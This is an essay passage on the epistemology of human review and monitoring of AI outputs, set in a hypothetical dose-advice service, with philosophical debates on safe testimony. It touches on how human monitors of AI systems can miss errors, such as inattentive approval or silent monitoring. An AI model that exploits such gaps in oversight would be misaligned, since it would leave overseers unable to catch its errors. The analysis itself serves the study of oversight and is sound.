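# Whether a human-AI system can be credited with the reliability of its human reviewers and monitors

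## The question and the concepts it needs

In many workplaces, an AI system drafts an answer or a decision, a person checks it, and someone else relies on the result. The AI system and the people and rules that check its output together form a supervised pipeline. A reviewer examines an output and accepts, rejects or corrects it before release. A monitor watches outputs and steps in only when they notice an error. The recipient is whoever believes the released output or acts on it. Anyone judging a supervised pipeline must decide whether to credit it with the reliability of its human checkers or only with that of the AI system. The answer depends partly on what reliability is and partly on what the checkers do.

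In a hypothetical service that answers patients' questions about medicine doses, an AI system drafts each answer, a pharmacist reads the draft and approves or changes it, and the service sends the result to the patient. Out of 1,000 drafts, 100 are wrong, for example because the dose is too high for a child's weight or the interval belongs to a different tablet. The numbers are invented, and round to simplify the arithmetic.

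### What "reliable" can describe

"Reliable" could describe the AI system, the pharmacist, the released answers or the patient's belief, and their reliability rates can differ considerably.

The AI system gets 900 drafts right out of 1,000, which is 90 per cent. Nothing the pharmacist does afterwards changes that figure.

Her own reliability is harder to define. If it means the share of her verdicts that are correct, a pharmacist who approved every draft unread would also score 90 per cent, because 900 of her approvals would be right, even though she had added nothing. Two other rates describe her work better. Her catch rate is the share of wrong drafts that she stops or corrects, and her harm rate is the share of correct drafts that she rejects or makes wrong. The whole-system reliability is the share of released answers that are correct, and it depends on the reliability of the drafts and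 on both of her rates.

The patient forms a belief after reading the answer the service releases. A patient who misreads "every eight hours" as "eight times a day" gets a false belief from a correct answer. The philosopher Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, calls a process such as reasoning or memory conditionally reliable when enough of the beliefs it produces are true, given that the beliefs fed into it are true. Careful reading works in a similar way. It turns true answers into true beliefs and false answers into false ones, so a careful patient's beliefs are about as accurate as the answers the service releases.

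In all these uses, reliability is the rate at which a process yields true or correct outputs over the cases in which people use it. A single answer is right or wrong and has no reliability of its own. Goldman likewise notes that only a type of process, not a single run of it, can produce true beliefs 80 per cent of the time. The rate also depends on the cases. An AI system that correctly answers 90 per cent of a month's questions about adult painkillers might do far worse on doses for newborns. Goldman leaves open whether the rate is the actual long-run frequency or a propensity, which includes how the process would perform in realistic situations that may never occur. For the dose service, this is the difference between its record in last month's log and how it would handle next month's questions, which is what the patient cares about and for which the log is only evidence.

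Engineers often define reliability differently. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) follows an IEEE engineering standard and defines it as the chance that a system runs for a given length of time, under given conditions, without failing. The same service can score very differently under the two definitions. Suppose 99 of every 100 released answers are right and errors are independent. The service is 99 per cent reliable when counted by answers, but its chance of giving 1,000 answers without a mistake is less than one in 20,000.

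### Process reliabilism, testimony and safety

Process reliabilism uses the rate to explain justification, holding that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. In Goldman's example, someone who has a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is better justified in believing that it is there than someone who glimpses it far off, because hasty looks at distant things mislead people more often. He names perception, memory and good reasoning as processes that justify beliefs, and wishful thinking and guesswork as processes that do not. He sets no exact threshold and does not require perfection, so a justified belief can be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the share of truths must presumably be well above one half. The unreviewed drafts easily meet that standard, but a service that sent out one wrong dose in ten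 would still be intolerable, so a process can justify a belief without being good enough for a given use.

The theory is hard to apply to a supervised pipeline. Goldman counts, "with some hesitation", only processes inside the believer's own nervous system, and the pharmacist is outside the patient's. Deciding where to draw that boundary, and how broadly to describe the process within it, is a separate problem.

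The patient has not worked out the dose herself. She relies on testimony, which is telling someone something in a way that lets them learn it from being told. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the everyday example of a friend who reports that your team won last night's game. A patient who reads "one tablet every eight hours" and believes it on the service's word is in a similar position. It is less clear who is telling her, because the AI system wrote the sentence, the pharmacist approved it and the service sent it under its own name. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* takes one person telling another as its basic case, though it allows in passing that a reliable robot without free will could be a testifier. Philosophers of testimony also disagree about what the hearer needs. Some think it is enough that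 the source is reliable. Others require the hearer to have positive reasons for thinking so, and on their view a patient who had never heard of the pharmacist might benefit little from the pharmacist's approval.

Epistemologists call a belief or statement safe if, formed on the same basis, it could not easily have been false. The usual example is Bertrand Russell's stopped clock. Someone looks at a clock that reads noon, and it is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The belief is true but not safe, because a glance a few minutes sooner or later would have produced a false one. Safety in this sense has nothing to do with harm. Engineers use the word differently. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition on conduct, counting a run as safe when the AI system finishes its task within policy or stops without doing damage.

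*The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists Timothy Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa as the foremost defenders of safety as a condition for knowledge. Williamson and Sosa allow no false belief in any situation close to the actual one, while Pritchard allows a few, provided that none occurs in a very close situation. This difference matters for human review because every reviewer has lapses. If the pharmacist misses one wrong draft in fifty through tiredness, a correct answer may fail the strict version of the condition but pass the milder one, depending on how close the situations in which the pharmacist is tired are to the actual one.

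A reliable process can produce an unsafe belief. Suppose the pipeline as a whole releases 99 correct answers in every 100. A parent asks how many millilitres of a children's syrup to give but doesn't say which of the two strengths on sale they have. The draft gives the dose for one strength, picked more or less at random. The pharmacist's screen doesn't show the strength, so she would approve either figure. If the pick happens to be right, the parent gets a true belief from a highly reliable process, but the belief is unsafe because the same question could just as easily have produced the wrong figure, and nobody would have stopped it.

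An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global from local reliability. Global reliability is the reliability of a type of process across all or many of its uses, while local reliability concerns getting the truth in situations tied to the particular one at hand. The 99 per cent is a global figure, but the parent's problem is local. If questions about two-strength syrups are rare, the service could get half of them wrong while barely lowering the average. One could reply that the relevant process is "answers about syrups whose strength nobody stated" rather than "answers from this service", and that this narrower process is unreliable as well as unsafe in its results. That may be right, but the parent has seen only the average across all questions.

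### Credit, and responsibility in law

Crediting a pipeline with its reviewer's reliability means ascribing a rate of correct answers to the pipeline. The claim is that a pharmacist's review of drafts before they reach the patient partly explains how often the released answers are right. "Credit" here is close to its bookkeeping sense. The claim concerns a whole run of answers, and it can be true without anyone deserving praise.

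People also give credit for a success, such as an archer's hit, when it comes from skill rather than a lucky gust. Sosa's later work applies a similar idea to knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to require that a belief be "apt and adroit", meaning roughly that it is skilfully formed and is correct because of that skill. When the dose service gives a correct answer, we can likewise ask whose skill, if anyone's, explains it.

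In ordinary cases, a reviewer can earn one of the two kinds of credit without the other. Suppose the AI system drafts the right dose, and the pharmacist checks it carefully and approves it. Her checking still counts toward the pipeline's reliability, because she would have caught many of the errors had there been any. But this correct dose is hardly her achievement, since the patient would have received it without her. Now suppose a different pharmacist approves nearly everything unread, but once spots a dangerous interaction that few of her colleagues would have known about. She deserves credit for that answer, though she barely improves the pipeline's overall reliability.

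Neither kind of credit determines who is legally liable when a patient is harmed. A court might hold the pharmacist liable for a wrong answer that she approved without reading, even though her approval added nothing to the system's reliability. It might instead hold the owner of the service liable for the one bad answer in an excellent year. Pan and colleagues also separate the two subjects in their list of difficulties that developers report, placing liability for an AI system's decisions under governance and reliability under technical performance. A pharmacist's signature may establish who is liable, but how strongly it shows that somebody read the draft depends on the pharmacist's reviewing habits.

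### Forms of supervision

Human checking appears to be common among AI agents in use, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. Pan and colleagues collected 306 survey responses between July and October 2025 and analysed the 86 that concerned systems in production or in a pilot. Of the 31 respondents who said how they evaluate their systems, 23 (74 per cent) rely on people to validate the outputs. Wang and colleagues cite the 74 per cent as a finding from a study of 86 systems, although it is based on only those 31 answers. Even a random sample of 31 would have a sampling error of about fifteen percentage points either way, and this sample was not random, because respondents probably came disproportionately from the survey team's own professional networks.

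The category is also wide. It includes end users who check outputs themselves, and the accompanying interviews describe checking during development as well as in live use. The 74 per cent is therefore not the share of systems in which a reviewer approves each output before release, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating their numbers as fixed estimates of prevalence. Human checking was still the most common method among those who answered, ahead of using a second language model to grade the outputs (52 per cent).

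"Checking" covers arrangements that differ in which outputs a person sees and when. Under full review, the pharmacist reads all 1,000 drafts before any patient does. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed uses full review. Its AI agent recommends repairs to online systems, and engineers decide on them and carry them out. Full review gives the pharmacist a chance to catch each of the 100 wrong drafts, but she must also read the 900 that need no correction. The extra reading can make her miss more errors because, as Wang and colleagues observe, the capacity for oversight depends on the reviewer's workload and on the evidence available to her.

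Under sample review she reads perhaps 50 drafts, drawn at random. On average, these will include five of the 100 wrong drafts, and the other 95 will go out to patients. Sampling therefore does little to improve that day's answers, but it helps estimate how often the drafts are wrong and gives somebody grounds to repair the system or switch it off if the rate climbs.

In a third arrangement, the AI system, or a second model that grades its work, gives each draft a confidence score, and the pharmacist sees only the drafts with low scores. A wrong draft with a high score goes straight to the patient, so she can catch only the errors in low-scoring drafts. To guard against this, one team in Pan and colleagues' interviews, whose AI agent prepares insurance approvals for clinicians, sends low-confidence cases to experts and also has people check a random share of the high-confidence ones.

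With monitoring, the AI system's answers go out as it writes them, while the pharmacist watches and can stop or correct any of them. Several of the interviewed teams run agents that handle requests from their own employees, with engineers who can intervene or override a decision. A silent monitor is one who has said nothing so far. She may have looked and found nothing wrong, missed an error, or been looking elsewhere. The patient receives the same answer in every case.

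## Whether a silent monitor can make an unreliable statement a source of knowledge

When a monitor says nothing, the patient has only the AI system's words. If those words could easily have been wrong, it is not obvious how the monitor's silence could let the patient learn from them. Philosophers of testimony have debated this problem since 2005, using an example set in a kitchen.

### The milk carton

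Goldberg (2005), in *Testimonial knowledge through unsafe testimony*, describes a writer named Frank who pours away the leftover milk each day after his cereal at dawn. He puts the empty carton back in the fridge until he takes out the rubbish at noon. Late one morning, his visiting sister Mary sees the carton, assumes it is full and tells her son Sonny that there is milk in the fridge. Sonny believes her. She is right, but only because Frank forgot to pour the milk away. Frank overhears her, realises his mistake and has no reason to speak. Had he emptied the carton as usual, he would have corrected her at once.

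Mary's statement is true but unsafe, because the carton is normally empty at that hour and she would have said the same thing after the same glance. Goldberg claims that Sonny's belief is still safe, because in nearby situations where Mary is wrong, Frank speaks up and Sonny does not end up with a false belief. If so, a hearer can learn something from a speaker who does not know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the case among challenges to the view that testimony can only pass on knowledge the speaker already has.

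Goldberg's conclusion requires Frank to be in the kitchen in the nearby situations as well as the actual one, hear what Mary says, know whether the carton is empty, and speak up if it is. Sonny then has to believe him. The story stipulates most of this, but Frank's knowledge of the carton is less secure than it looks. He knows there is milk only because Mary's remark reminded him. Otherwise he would presumably have said the carton was empty and talked Sonny out of a true belief. That would not make Sonny's actual belief unsafe, since the false belief would rest on Frank's word instead of Mary's. But it shows that someone who would catch every false statement might also "correct" some true ones.

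### When the monitor steps in

In *Learning from Words* (2008), Jennifer Lackey replied to Goldberg with a dilemma, which Madison reconstructs in *On The Possibility of Knowledge Through Unsafe Testimony* (2020). In Lackey's sequence of events, Mary speaks, Sonny forms his belief, Frank monitors, and Sonny keeps his belief. When Sonny first believes that there is milk, his belief is unsafe because it rests only on Mary's testimony. Once Frank has had a chance to object, the belief may become safe, but by then it also rests on Frank's monitoring. Sonny therefore never has a safe belief that rests on unsafe testimony alone.

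Only the first half of the dilemma is a serious problem for a supervised pipeline, because it means that for some period the patient relies on the AI system alone. In the second half, Frank can make the belief safe, and the only objection is to calling the result purely testimonial. Anyone who wants to credit the dose service with its pharmacist's work can accept that objection, because they already think the patient depends on her as well as on the AI system.

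In the kitchen that period lasts a second or two, and Madison disputes even that. Frank is in the room and hears Mary as she speaks, so he is already prepared to correct her when Sonny forms his belief. But suppose the carton had been empty. Sonny believes his mother as soon as she finishes her sentence, and a moment later Frank says there is no milk. For that moment Sonny holds a false belief, formed in the same way as the true one. Lackey therefore seems right about the moment Sonny forms his belief, however quick Frank is. Madison's ordering helps only if Frank can interrupt before Sonny forms the belief, or if a belief has to last a little while before it counts. The delay matters little when it lasts a second, but at work it may last an hour.

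### Whether silence counts as a contribution

Lackey and Charlie Pelling, who criticised Goldberg's examples in 2013, both describe Frank as silently monitoring. They say that Sonny's belief is not purely testimonial because it depends on an act that is not testimony. Madison agrees that the belief is not purely testimonial but doubts that there is any such act. Frank overhears a remark and is reminded of something, and neither is an action. He is not listening for errors or trying to protect Sonny from them. Sonny's belief rests instead on Frank's presence and on what Frank would have done had Mary been wrong.

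This seems right, and it explains why a monitor's silence has no value in itself. On a day without errors, a watchful pharmacist and one dozing at the same screen are equally silent and leave the same log, but only the watchful one would have objected to a wrong dose.

Madison also concludes that if Frank's presence makes Sonny's belief safe, it makes Mary's statement safe too, so the case contains no unsafe testimony. A referee objected that this conflicts with Pelling's definition, on which a statement is safe if there is no close situation in which the speaker says the same thing falsely on the same basis. If the carton had been empty, Mary would have taken the same look and said the same words. Madison answers that the basis of a statement can include more than what the speaker saw, and that here it includes Frank. Sonny relies on his mother's standing assertion, meaning one that nobody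 has corrected, and Frank would have corrected it if it had been false.

Widening the basis in this way risks making every true statement safe, because if anything that helps to make a statement true may count as part of its basis, then the milk may count. Pelling raises this worry about a different example. Frank can count as part of the basis without this result, because he would be in the kitchen whether or not the carton was full, whereas the milk is there only if Mary is right. The appeal to a standing assertion is less convincing, because if the carton had been empty, Mary would still have told Sonny something false, even if she took it back two seconds later. A false sentence that somebody has already read and believed is harder to ignore than one that an editor strikes out before printing.

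Much of the disagreement comes from how strictly the participants define testimonial belief. On what Madison calls the strict conception, a belief is testimonial only if its standing as justified or known depends on testimony alone. On the liberal conception, it may also depend on other things. Pelling shows that the liberal conception makes Goldberg's thesis easy to establish. Suppose John phones to say that he can see a red barn. The area is full of fake barns that were red until yesterday, so his true report might easily have been false. The person he calls knows that somebody has since repainted all the fakes blue. Her belief, which combines his report with her own knowledge, is safe. Madison suspects that nobody has testimonial knowledge on the strict conception, since no sentence can by itself guarantee the circumstances that keep a belief from being easily false. Madison therefore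 recommends the liberal conception, on which it is unsurprising that a hearer can learn from an unsafe statement plus something that makes up for its weakness.

Graham (2016) reaches a similar position in *Testimonial Knowledge*, arguing that the hearer's belief must have a safe basis, but that the speaker need not know the fact or even state it reliably. In one of his examples, adapted from Robert Nozick, a man visits his sick mother in hospital and tells her that her grandson is well. He knows this, but he would have said it even if the boy were ill, to spare her feelings, so she does not learn it from him. Similarly, a pharmacist may know that the dose on her screen is right, but if she would have approved any dose to keep the queue moving, the patient does not learn from her approval that the dose is right.

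In a contrasting case from Graham, Sally always misreports the animals she sees, saying "horse" when she has seen a deer. A surgeon who cannot cure her secretly alters her twin Henrietta's hearing so that Henrietta hears "deer" whenever Sally says "horse". Henrietta therefore forms true beliefs from Sally's false reports. Graham holds that Henrietta knows about the deer because she relies on the whole information channel, which would not easily mislead her. This may not be testimony, since Sally never said that there was a deer, and Graham has to broaden the category to include it. But ordinary review can have the same structure. If an AI system always gives a dose in the wrong unit and the pharmacist always converts it, patients get true answers even though the system's drafts are false.

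### Protection without a monitor

Goldberg and Pelling also offer cases in which nobody stands by to correct the speaker. In Goldberg's *How lucky can you get?* (2007), Ralph is a devoted New York Yankees fan. He passes on newspaper reports of wins, but he cannot accept reports of losses and tells people that the team won anyway, though he sounds less sure. Joan knows this and believes him only when he sounds confident. The Yankees win a game that they could easily have lost, Ralph reads about it and tells Joan confidently, and she believes him. Goldberg counts Ralph's statement as unsafe, because he would have claimed a win even if they had lost, but Joan's belief as safe, because she would then have rejected his claim.

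Madison objects that Joan relies on Ralph's tone and her knowledge of what it means, as well as on his words. Madison and Pelling both object that Ralph's statement was safe after all, because this time he took the result from a newspaper, and newspapers rarely get a score wrong. He was lucky to have good news to report but, given his evidence, not lucky to be right. Madison compares him to someone who happens to notice a poster for a play and so learns when it is on. Someone who reads a poster with a random date from a broken printer does not learn this, even if the date is correct.

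The objection about the newspaper seems strong enough to show that the example is not a case of unsafe testimony. Joan's policy is still a good one. It resembles that of a service that releases only drafts to which the AI system gives a high confidence score. Such a rule protects patients to the extent that confidence correlates with accuracy, and Goldberg stipulates this correlation in Ralph's case.

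Pelling's own example also removes the hearer's background knowledge. Farmer Fred constantly suspects Randy of trespassing. When he hears a rustle in the bushes, he jumps to the conclusion that it is Randy and shouts that Randy is on his land. He is right, but he could easily have been wrong, because plenty of wild animals live nearby. Fred's land stretches much further than his voice carries, so Randy could have heard the shout only if he was trespassing. Randy's belief that he is on Fred's land is therefore safe, although Fred's statement is not. Nobody else is present to share the credit, and Randy does no clever reasoning about Fred's tone.

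Madison replies that Randy's belief is safe only if we hold fixed where the two men are and how loudly Fred shouts. If Fred shouted from the edge of his property, Randy might hear him from the road and wrongly conclude that he was trespassing. Pelling rules this out by supposing that Fred could not easily have been near the edge. But then the safety of Randy's belief depends partly on geography, which is not testimony. Madison is right about the strict conception, although it is then hard to say which other factors belong to the basis of a belief. Madison excludes the laws of logic and events of 5,000 years ago because they do not contribute directly to the belief's standing, but does not make very clear what counts as direct.

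In the farmer's case nobody catches an error. Fred is as careless as ever, and the protection comes from who can hear him. A dose service could similarly protect parents by refusing every question that leaves out the child's weight or the strength of the syrup. The drafts would be no better and nobody would have read them, but some of the false ones would never reach a parent. So even if a pipeline with a pharmacist in it gives patients safe answers, the refusal rule may be protecting them rather than the pharmacist.

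### Children who believe everyone

Children learn a great deal from what people tell them, even though a small child who believes whatever adults say seems to be using a poor method, since she would have believed a falsehood just as readily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents such learning mainly as a difficulty for the view that hearers need positive reasons for trusting a speaker, because three-year-olds have not lived long enough to have any. It is also a difficulty for the view that hearers don't need such reasons but do need some ability to tell good informants from bad.

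Adler explains in a review of Goldberg's *Anti-Individualism* that Goldberg's solution is to look beyond the child. Guardians restrict whom the child listens to, and they respond critically when she repeats something doubtful. Goldberg treats this as part of how the child forms beliefs, so he thinks we should hold it fixed when we ask whether she could easily have been wrong. Her credulity then matters less, because fewer falsehoods reach her than one would expect. Goldberg also limits the problem to very young children, citing psychological research in which children develop a more critical kind of trust between the ages of three and four. He predicts that when a child hears something from an unreliable informant, our judgement about whether she learns it will vary with how vigilant her guardians are.

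Caregivers are a better model for a supervised pipeline than Frank is, because they protect the child on an ongoing basis, while Frank just happened to be in the kitchen. They can also act either before or after the child hears something. A mother who picks a truthful babysitter has acted beforehand, so Lackey's point about timing does not apply. It does apply if she corrects a false story when the child repeats it at dinner, because by then the child has believed it all afternoon.

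In *Discrimination and Testimonial Knowledge*, Greco (2007) rejects Goldberg's solution and several others. He argues that the problem extends beyond small children and their caregivers, and his own solution posits a social dimension of knowledge that he thinks nobody had noticed. His later work draws on Edward Craig's approach, which explains knowledge by asking what the concept is for.

The dose service shows how the problem can extend to adults. Patients ask about doses because they do not know them, and most could not tell a plausible wrong answer from a right one. On Goldberg's approach, the pharmacist would make that distinction for them. One difficulty is that protection makes a child's beliefs more accurate without making her any better at judging informants. If knowing something requires an ability of one's own, Goldberg has explained why the child is usually right but not why she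 knows. A social account could reply that the ability may belong to the people around her. On either view, other people can affect whether the child knows. The two views differ on how, but this difference has little bearing on how often she is right.

### The argument that generative AI is unsafe

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, uses the safety condition to argue that no one can gain knowledge simply by trusting generative AI. He accepts that it is generally reliable, in the sense that its answers are very probably accurate. But he argues that trust is appropriate only when the outcome could not easily fail to occur, so it is not appropriate to trust a parachute that opens 99 per cent of the time but nearly jams at every pull. He applies the same standard to belief. Someone who thinks about the odds can be almost certain that a lottery ticket has lost, but does not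 know it, because the ticket would have won if a few balls had fallen differently. Someone can know that the ticket has lost, however, by reading the result in a respected newspaper.

Pritchard argues that generative AI resembles the bad parachute. It makes up facts and even sources, and usually withdraws them as soon as a user objects. He takes this to show indifference to the truth, since someone who was confused or lying would not give way so easily. He adds that an AI system can describe an image correctly, then get it wildly wrong after a change too slight for people to see. He concludes that even generative AI's correct answers could easily have been false.

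This last step is the weakest, because errors elsewhere in an AI system's output do not show that a particular correct answer could easily have been wrong. A system that invents references on obscure topics might still give the usual adult dose of a common painkiller every time, however the patient words the question. Pritchard's image example is the right sort of evidence because it concerns very small changes, but the work he cites for it dates from 2019 and is little evidence about questions on medicines. Asking the same dose question in many slightly different ways would provide better evidence.

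It is also unclear how rare an error has to be before it stops counting as nearby. Adler raises this doubt against Goldberg with an example. Marcia regularly sees fresh sunflowers in her neighbour's window and believes, correctly, that today's are fresh. On an unusual day when the neighbour could not get fresh ones, she would put out perfect fakes. Adler asks whether Marcia is therefore merely lucky to be right on a normal day, and says that anyone who answers yes has to explain how we can learn anything from past experience. A defender of the AI system could say the same about errors that occur only on strange questions. In *Unsafe knowledge*, Comesaña (2005) offers a counterexample to the underlying premise that knowledge must be safe. If he is right, an unsafe source might still give knowledge, though a patient would have good reason to prefer a safe one.

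Pritchard also argues that AI does not deserve the kind of trust we place in people, because it does not understand or believe what it presents. Even if he is right, a patient could still learn from it. Lackey describes a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately because that is her job. Many philosophers think that her pupils learn it from her, and Pritchard himself says that they should rely on what she tells them. Horvath (2008), in *Testimony, Transmission, and Safety*, goes further and uses a safety account of knowledge to argue that nobody in the chain needs a source for the fact other than testimony. The drafting system's lack of belief therefore matters less than whether the patient could easily have received a false answer.

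Pritchard's conclusion covers only people whose sole basis for a belief is that it came from generative AI. Those who check the output, or have independent support for it, may have a safe basis. Several of his examples of things we can rely on involve a second safeguard. Skydivers carry a reserve parachute so that one failure does not kill them. Newspapers go to great lengths to print the right lottery numbers. A customer can rely on a slapdash tax adviser, without trusting him, if the adviser's boss regularly audits his work. Pritchard's argument may therefore be sound for the AI system's drafts but fail for the answers that a good pharmacist releases.

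But comparing human review to a reserve parachute makes review look better than it is. A skydiver can tell when the main parachute has failed, but a pharmacist has to spot a wrong dose that looks much like a right one. A reserve is also no use if the same fault jams both parachutes.

### Review before release and correction afterwards

Suppose a parent asks an AI system how often to give a child a syrup. The system drafts the right interval, but on another run it might have drafted the one for adults. A pharmacist who knows the children's interval well reads every draft before release. She approves this draft and would have corrected the other. The draft is unsafe because it could easily have been wrong, but the released answer is safe with respect to this error.

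The objections to the milk carton example have little force here. The parent has nothing to believe until the pharmacist has finished, so the parent never relies on the AI system alone. The pharmacist also has to approve the draft, which makes her contribution an act even on Madison's view. If she goes to lunch, the parent gets no answer until she returns, whereas answers keep going out while a monitor is at lunch, and patients see no difference.

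Whether review makes a given answer safe depends on whether the reviewer would have caught the errors that could easily have occurred in that case. Her overall catch rate does not settle this. A pharmacist who catches 95 of every 100 wrong drafts may be unable to catch a wrong guess about a syrup's strength when her screen omits the strength. Another pharmacist who catches only half may never miss an adult dosing interval in an answer about a child.

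Chance lapses are harder to assess. If a moment's inattention could let any wrong draft through, Pritchard's lottery example suggests that the rarity of such moments is not enough for safety. But a patient gets a wrong answer only if the draft is wrong and her attention lapses at the same time. The definition of safety does not settle whether an error that requires two small mishaps is a remote possibility or a close one.

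Even perfect review does not remove the luck in a patient's choice of service. Graham discusses Lackey's case of Pierre, who arrives in Chicago and asks the nearest passer-by for directions. She is the only reliable person in that part of the city, and everyone else is a liar or incompetent. Graham denies that Pierre learns the way from her, because he could easily have asked someone else. By the same reasoning, a patient who picks the one reviewed service from ten that look identical would not know the dose, even though the pharmacist did everything right. Adler, discussing similar cases, takes seriously the possibility that trusting the right person gives knowledge even when finding her was luck.

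The result is different when the monitor corrects answers after their release. Suppose the service sends its answer at 9.00, the parent reads it at 9.01 and the pharmacist checks it at 9.20. She would send a correction within seconds if the answer were wrong, but it is right, so she sends nothing. Between 9.01 and 9.20 the parent is relying on the AI system alone, and if Pritchard is right about such systems, the parent does not yet know the dose. After 9.20 the belief may be safe, provided that a correction would have arrived and the parent would have read it. The parent notices no change, as one should expect if safety depends partly on circumstances outside the believer's mind, as Madison argues.

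Madison's standing assertion cannot make the answer a source of knowledge during the first twenty minutes. Frank heard Mary as she spoke, but the pharmacist had not yet looked at the answer, and a false one would have gone uncorrected until she did. The pharmacist would be more like Frank if she watched each answer appear and could stop it before the parent finished reading.

The delay matters most when people act quickly. A parent who gives the syrup at 9.10 acts on a belief that nobody has yet checked, and a correction at 9.20 would come too late for that dose. If the first dose is due at bedtime, the twenty-minute delay does no harm, as long as the parent would see the correction before then.

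## Deciding what belongs to the process

Late on a Friday afternoon, the dose service tells a parent to give a syrup every six hours. The answer came from a process we can describe as the AI system, the AI system plus a pharmacist, or the AI system plus a tired pharmacist on a Friday. All three descriptions are correct, and each has its own reliability. The AI system gets 90 per cent of its drafts right. If the pharmacist corrects 80 of every 100 wrong drafts over a whole week and spoils none of the right ones, 98 per cent of the released answers are right. If she corrects only 40 of every 100 late on Fridays, 94 per cent of the answers released in those hours are right.

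Counting the pharmacist as part of the process raises the figure from 90 to 98 per cent, and describing the same people and machines more narrowly lowers it to 94 per cent. Anyone who credits the service with its reviewer's reliability has to defend both choices, because otherwise they could pick whichever description gives the figure they like best.

### How narrowly to describe the process

Epistemologists call the difficulty of choosing how to describe a process the generality problem. Process reliabilism ties justification to the reliability of a type of process, but any single run belongs to many types, and the theory doesn't specify which one counts. Fricker, in *Unreliable Testimony*, gives the example of a garage mechanic who is right about cars and hopeless at driving directions. A customer who would believe him on either subject believes what he says about her engine. Her method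 is reliable if described as "believing the mechanic about cars" but unreliable if described as "believing the mechanic". Fricker observes that describing a method more narrowly usually makes it easier for a belief to count as reliable, although narrowing the pharmacist's work to Fridays has the opposite effect.

Defining a method narrowly enough makes reliability useless as a standard. For example, nobody can get a false belief by "learning something from a person who knows it". Fricker calls this way of defining methods a "cheap trick for reliabilism". The dose service could do the same by quoting its accuracy for "drafts whose errors the pharmacist noticed".

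A fair description uses only features that somebody could know before finding out whether the answer was right, such as the day of the week, the subject of the question and the pharmacist's workload. Usually several descriptions are fair, and the choice between them depends on the decision. A hospital choosing between two AI systems may want the 90 per cent figure. A parent deciding whether to use the service needs the 98 per cent figure. A parent reading an answer at five on a Friday would do better to use the 94 per cent figure, if it is published.

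Fricker's own proposal, which she calls approved-list reliabilism, fixes the types according to what people already accept. In her view, people have an informal list of ways of getting knowledge, which includes perception, memory and the testimony of others but not wishful thinking or reading tea leaves. Methods get on the list because people believe them to be reliable across the situations they are used to. Once a method is on the list, any normal use of it that yields a true belief yields knowledge, even if the method is unreliable in that particular situation.

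Fricker supports this with the story of Cyril, whose wife Maud has begun an affair. When Maud comes home late, it is usually because of work and occasionally because she has been with her lover, but she always says she was working. Cyril has every reason to trust her and could not detect the lie. Fricker thinks that on an evening when Maud really was working, Cyril knows where she was because someone who knew has told him, even though he might easily have been deceived. She compares him to a customer who still gets his medicine, though he reaches the chemist in time only because it happens to be closing late that day.

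Fricker is much less willing to say that a hearer knows when the speaker was right only by chance, since that speaker has no knowledge to pass on. This distinction fits the dose service quite well, because a pharmacist who has worked out the dose has knowledge to pass on to the patient, while one who clicks "approve" without reading the draft does not, even when the draft is right.

The approved list has a serious drawback as a way of assessing a service, though, because Fricker says that a method gets on it according to what people believe about the method, whether or not they are right. "Checked by a pharmacist" would probably get on because people trust pharmacists, even if nobody had counted how many wrong doses the pharmacist lets through. The types on the list are also too broad to reveal the Friday problem. The list is more convincing as an account of how people ordinarily attribute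 knowledge, which is how Fricker presents it. Her passing remark about testimony is more useful here. She doubts that there is any worthwhile generalisation about the reliability of testimony as a whole, and suggests looking for generalisations about particular speakers, topics and social settings.

### Whether the process extends into other people's minds

The other choice is whom to include. In *Relying on Others* (2010), Goldberg proposes moving Goldman's boundary beyond the believer's nervous system. His extendedness hypothesis, quoted in Gerken's *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others* (2012), is that testimony and the thinking behind it are "part of the testimonial belief-forming process itself". On this view, when a friend tells you that your team won, the process whose reliability justifies your belief begins with how the friend found out. Goldberg's claim is only about which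 mental processes to count when assessing the belief, and he does not claim that the friend's mind becomes part of yours.

Gerken illustrates what is at stake with two hearers. One hears a true statement from a competent and honest speaker, and the other hears the same statement from someone who is trying to mislead him but accidentally says something true. Both form a true belief, but nearly everyone agrees that only the first has knowledge. Orthodox reliabilists, who count only processes inside the believer's own mind, can say that both hearers are justified and that the second is right only by luck. Goldberg says that the second is not justified, because the process that produced his belief began in the mind of the deceptive speaker and is unreliable.

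One of Goldberg's arguments compares testimony with memory. Suppose a woman guesses a date, forgets that she guessed, and years later recalls it perfectly. However good her memory is, her belief is no better justified than the guess was. Reliabilists therefore assess the belief by looking back past the act of remembering to how she first formed it. Goldberg thinks testimony works the same way, with another person in place of an earlier self, because in both cases the output is only as reliable as the input.

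A second argument concerns a sincere speaker who glances at a partly hidden object, some way off and in poor light, and identifies it as something familiar. She is right, but her glance was not quite good enough for knowledge. She tells a friend, who believes her. According to Goldberg, the friend does not know either, even though his informants are generally reliable and she is reliable on most subjects. Goldberg finds no unusual luck that would explain this, so he concludes that the friend's belief lacks justification and that the fault lies in the speaker's process.

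Goldberg also argues that orthodox reliabilists have no good reason for drawing the boundary where they do. They already accept that a speaker's fault can prevent the hearer from knowing something, so he asks why such a fault cannot also affect whether the hearer is justified.

The philosopher Anna-Sara Malmgren finds none of this decisive. She thinks the orthodox boundary is obviously attractive, because whether someone's belief is justified seems to depend on how that person handles the information that reaches them, not on how other people handled theirs. Everybody agrees that knowledge depends on things outside the believer, but it does not follow that justification does too. She also questions the glance example. She has no firm intuition that the friend lacks knowledge, and an orthodox reliabilist could explain the case in ways that Goldberg does not consider.

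Her objection to the comparison with memory is more technical. Memory takes in beliefs, which can be justified or unjustified, whereas testimony takes in statements, which in her view cannot be either. Goldberg avoids this difference by requiring only that the input come from a mental process with its own reliability. But he wants to distinguish perception from testimony, and vision seems to meet this requirement too, because perceptual beliefs depend on earlier processing in the visual system. Gerken makes the same complaint and suspects Goldberg of tailoring the category to fit his conclusion.

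Malmgren then gives three cases in which the process would spread to people who have told the believer nothing:

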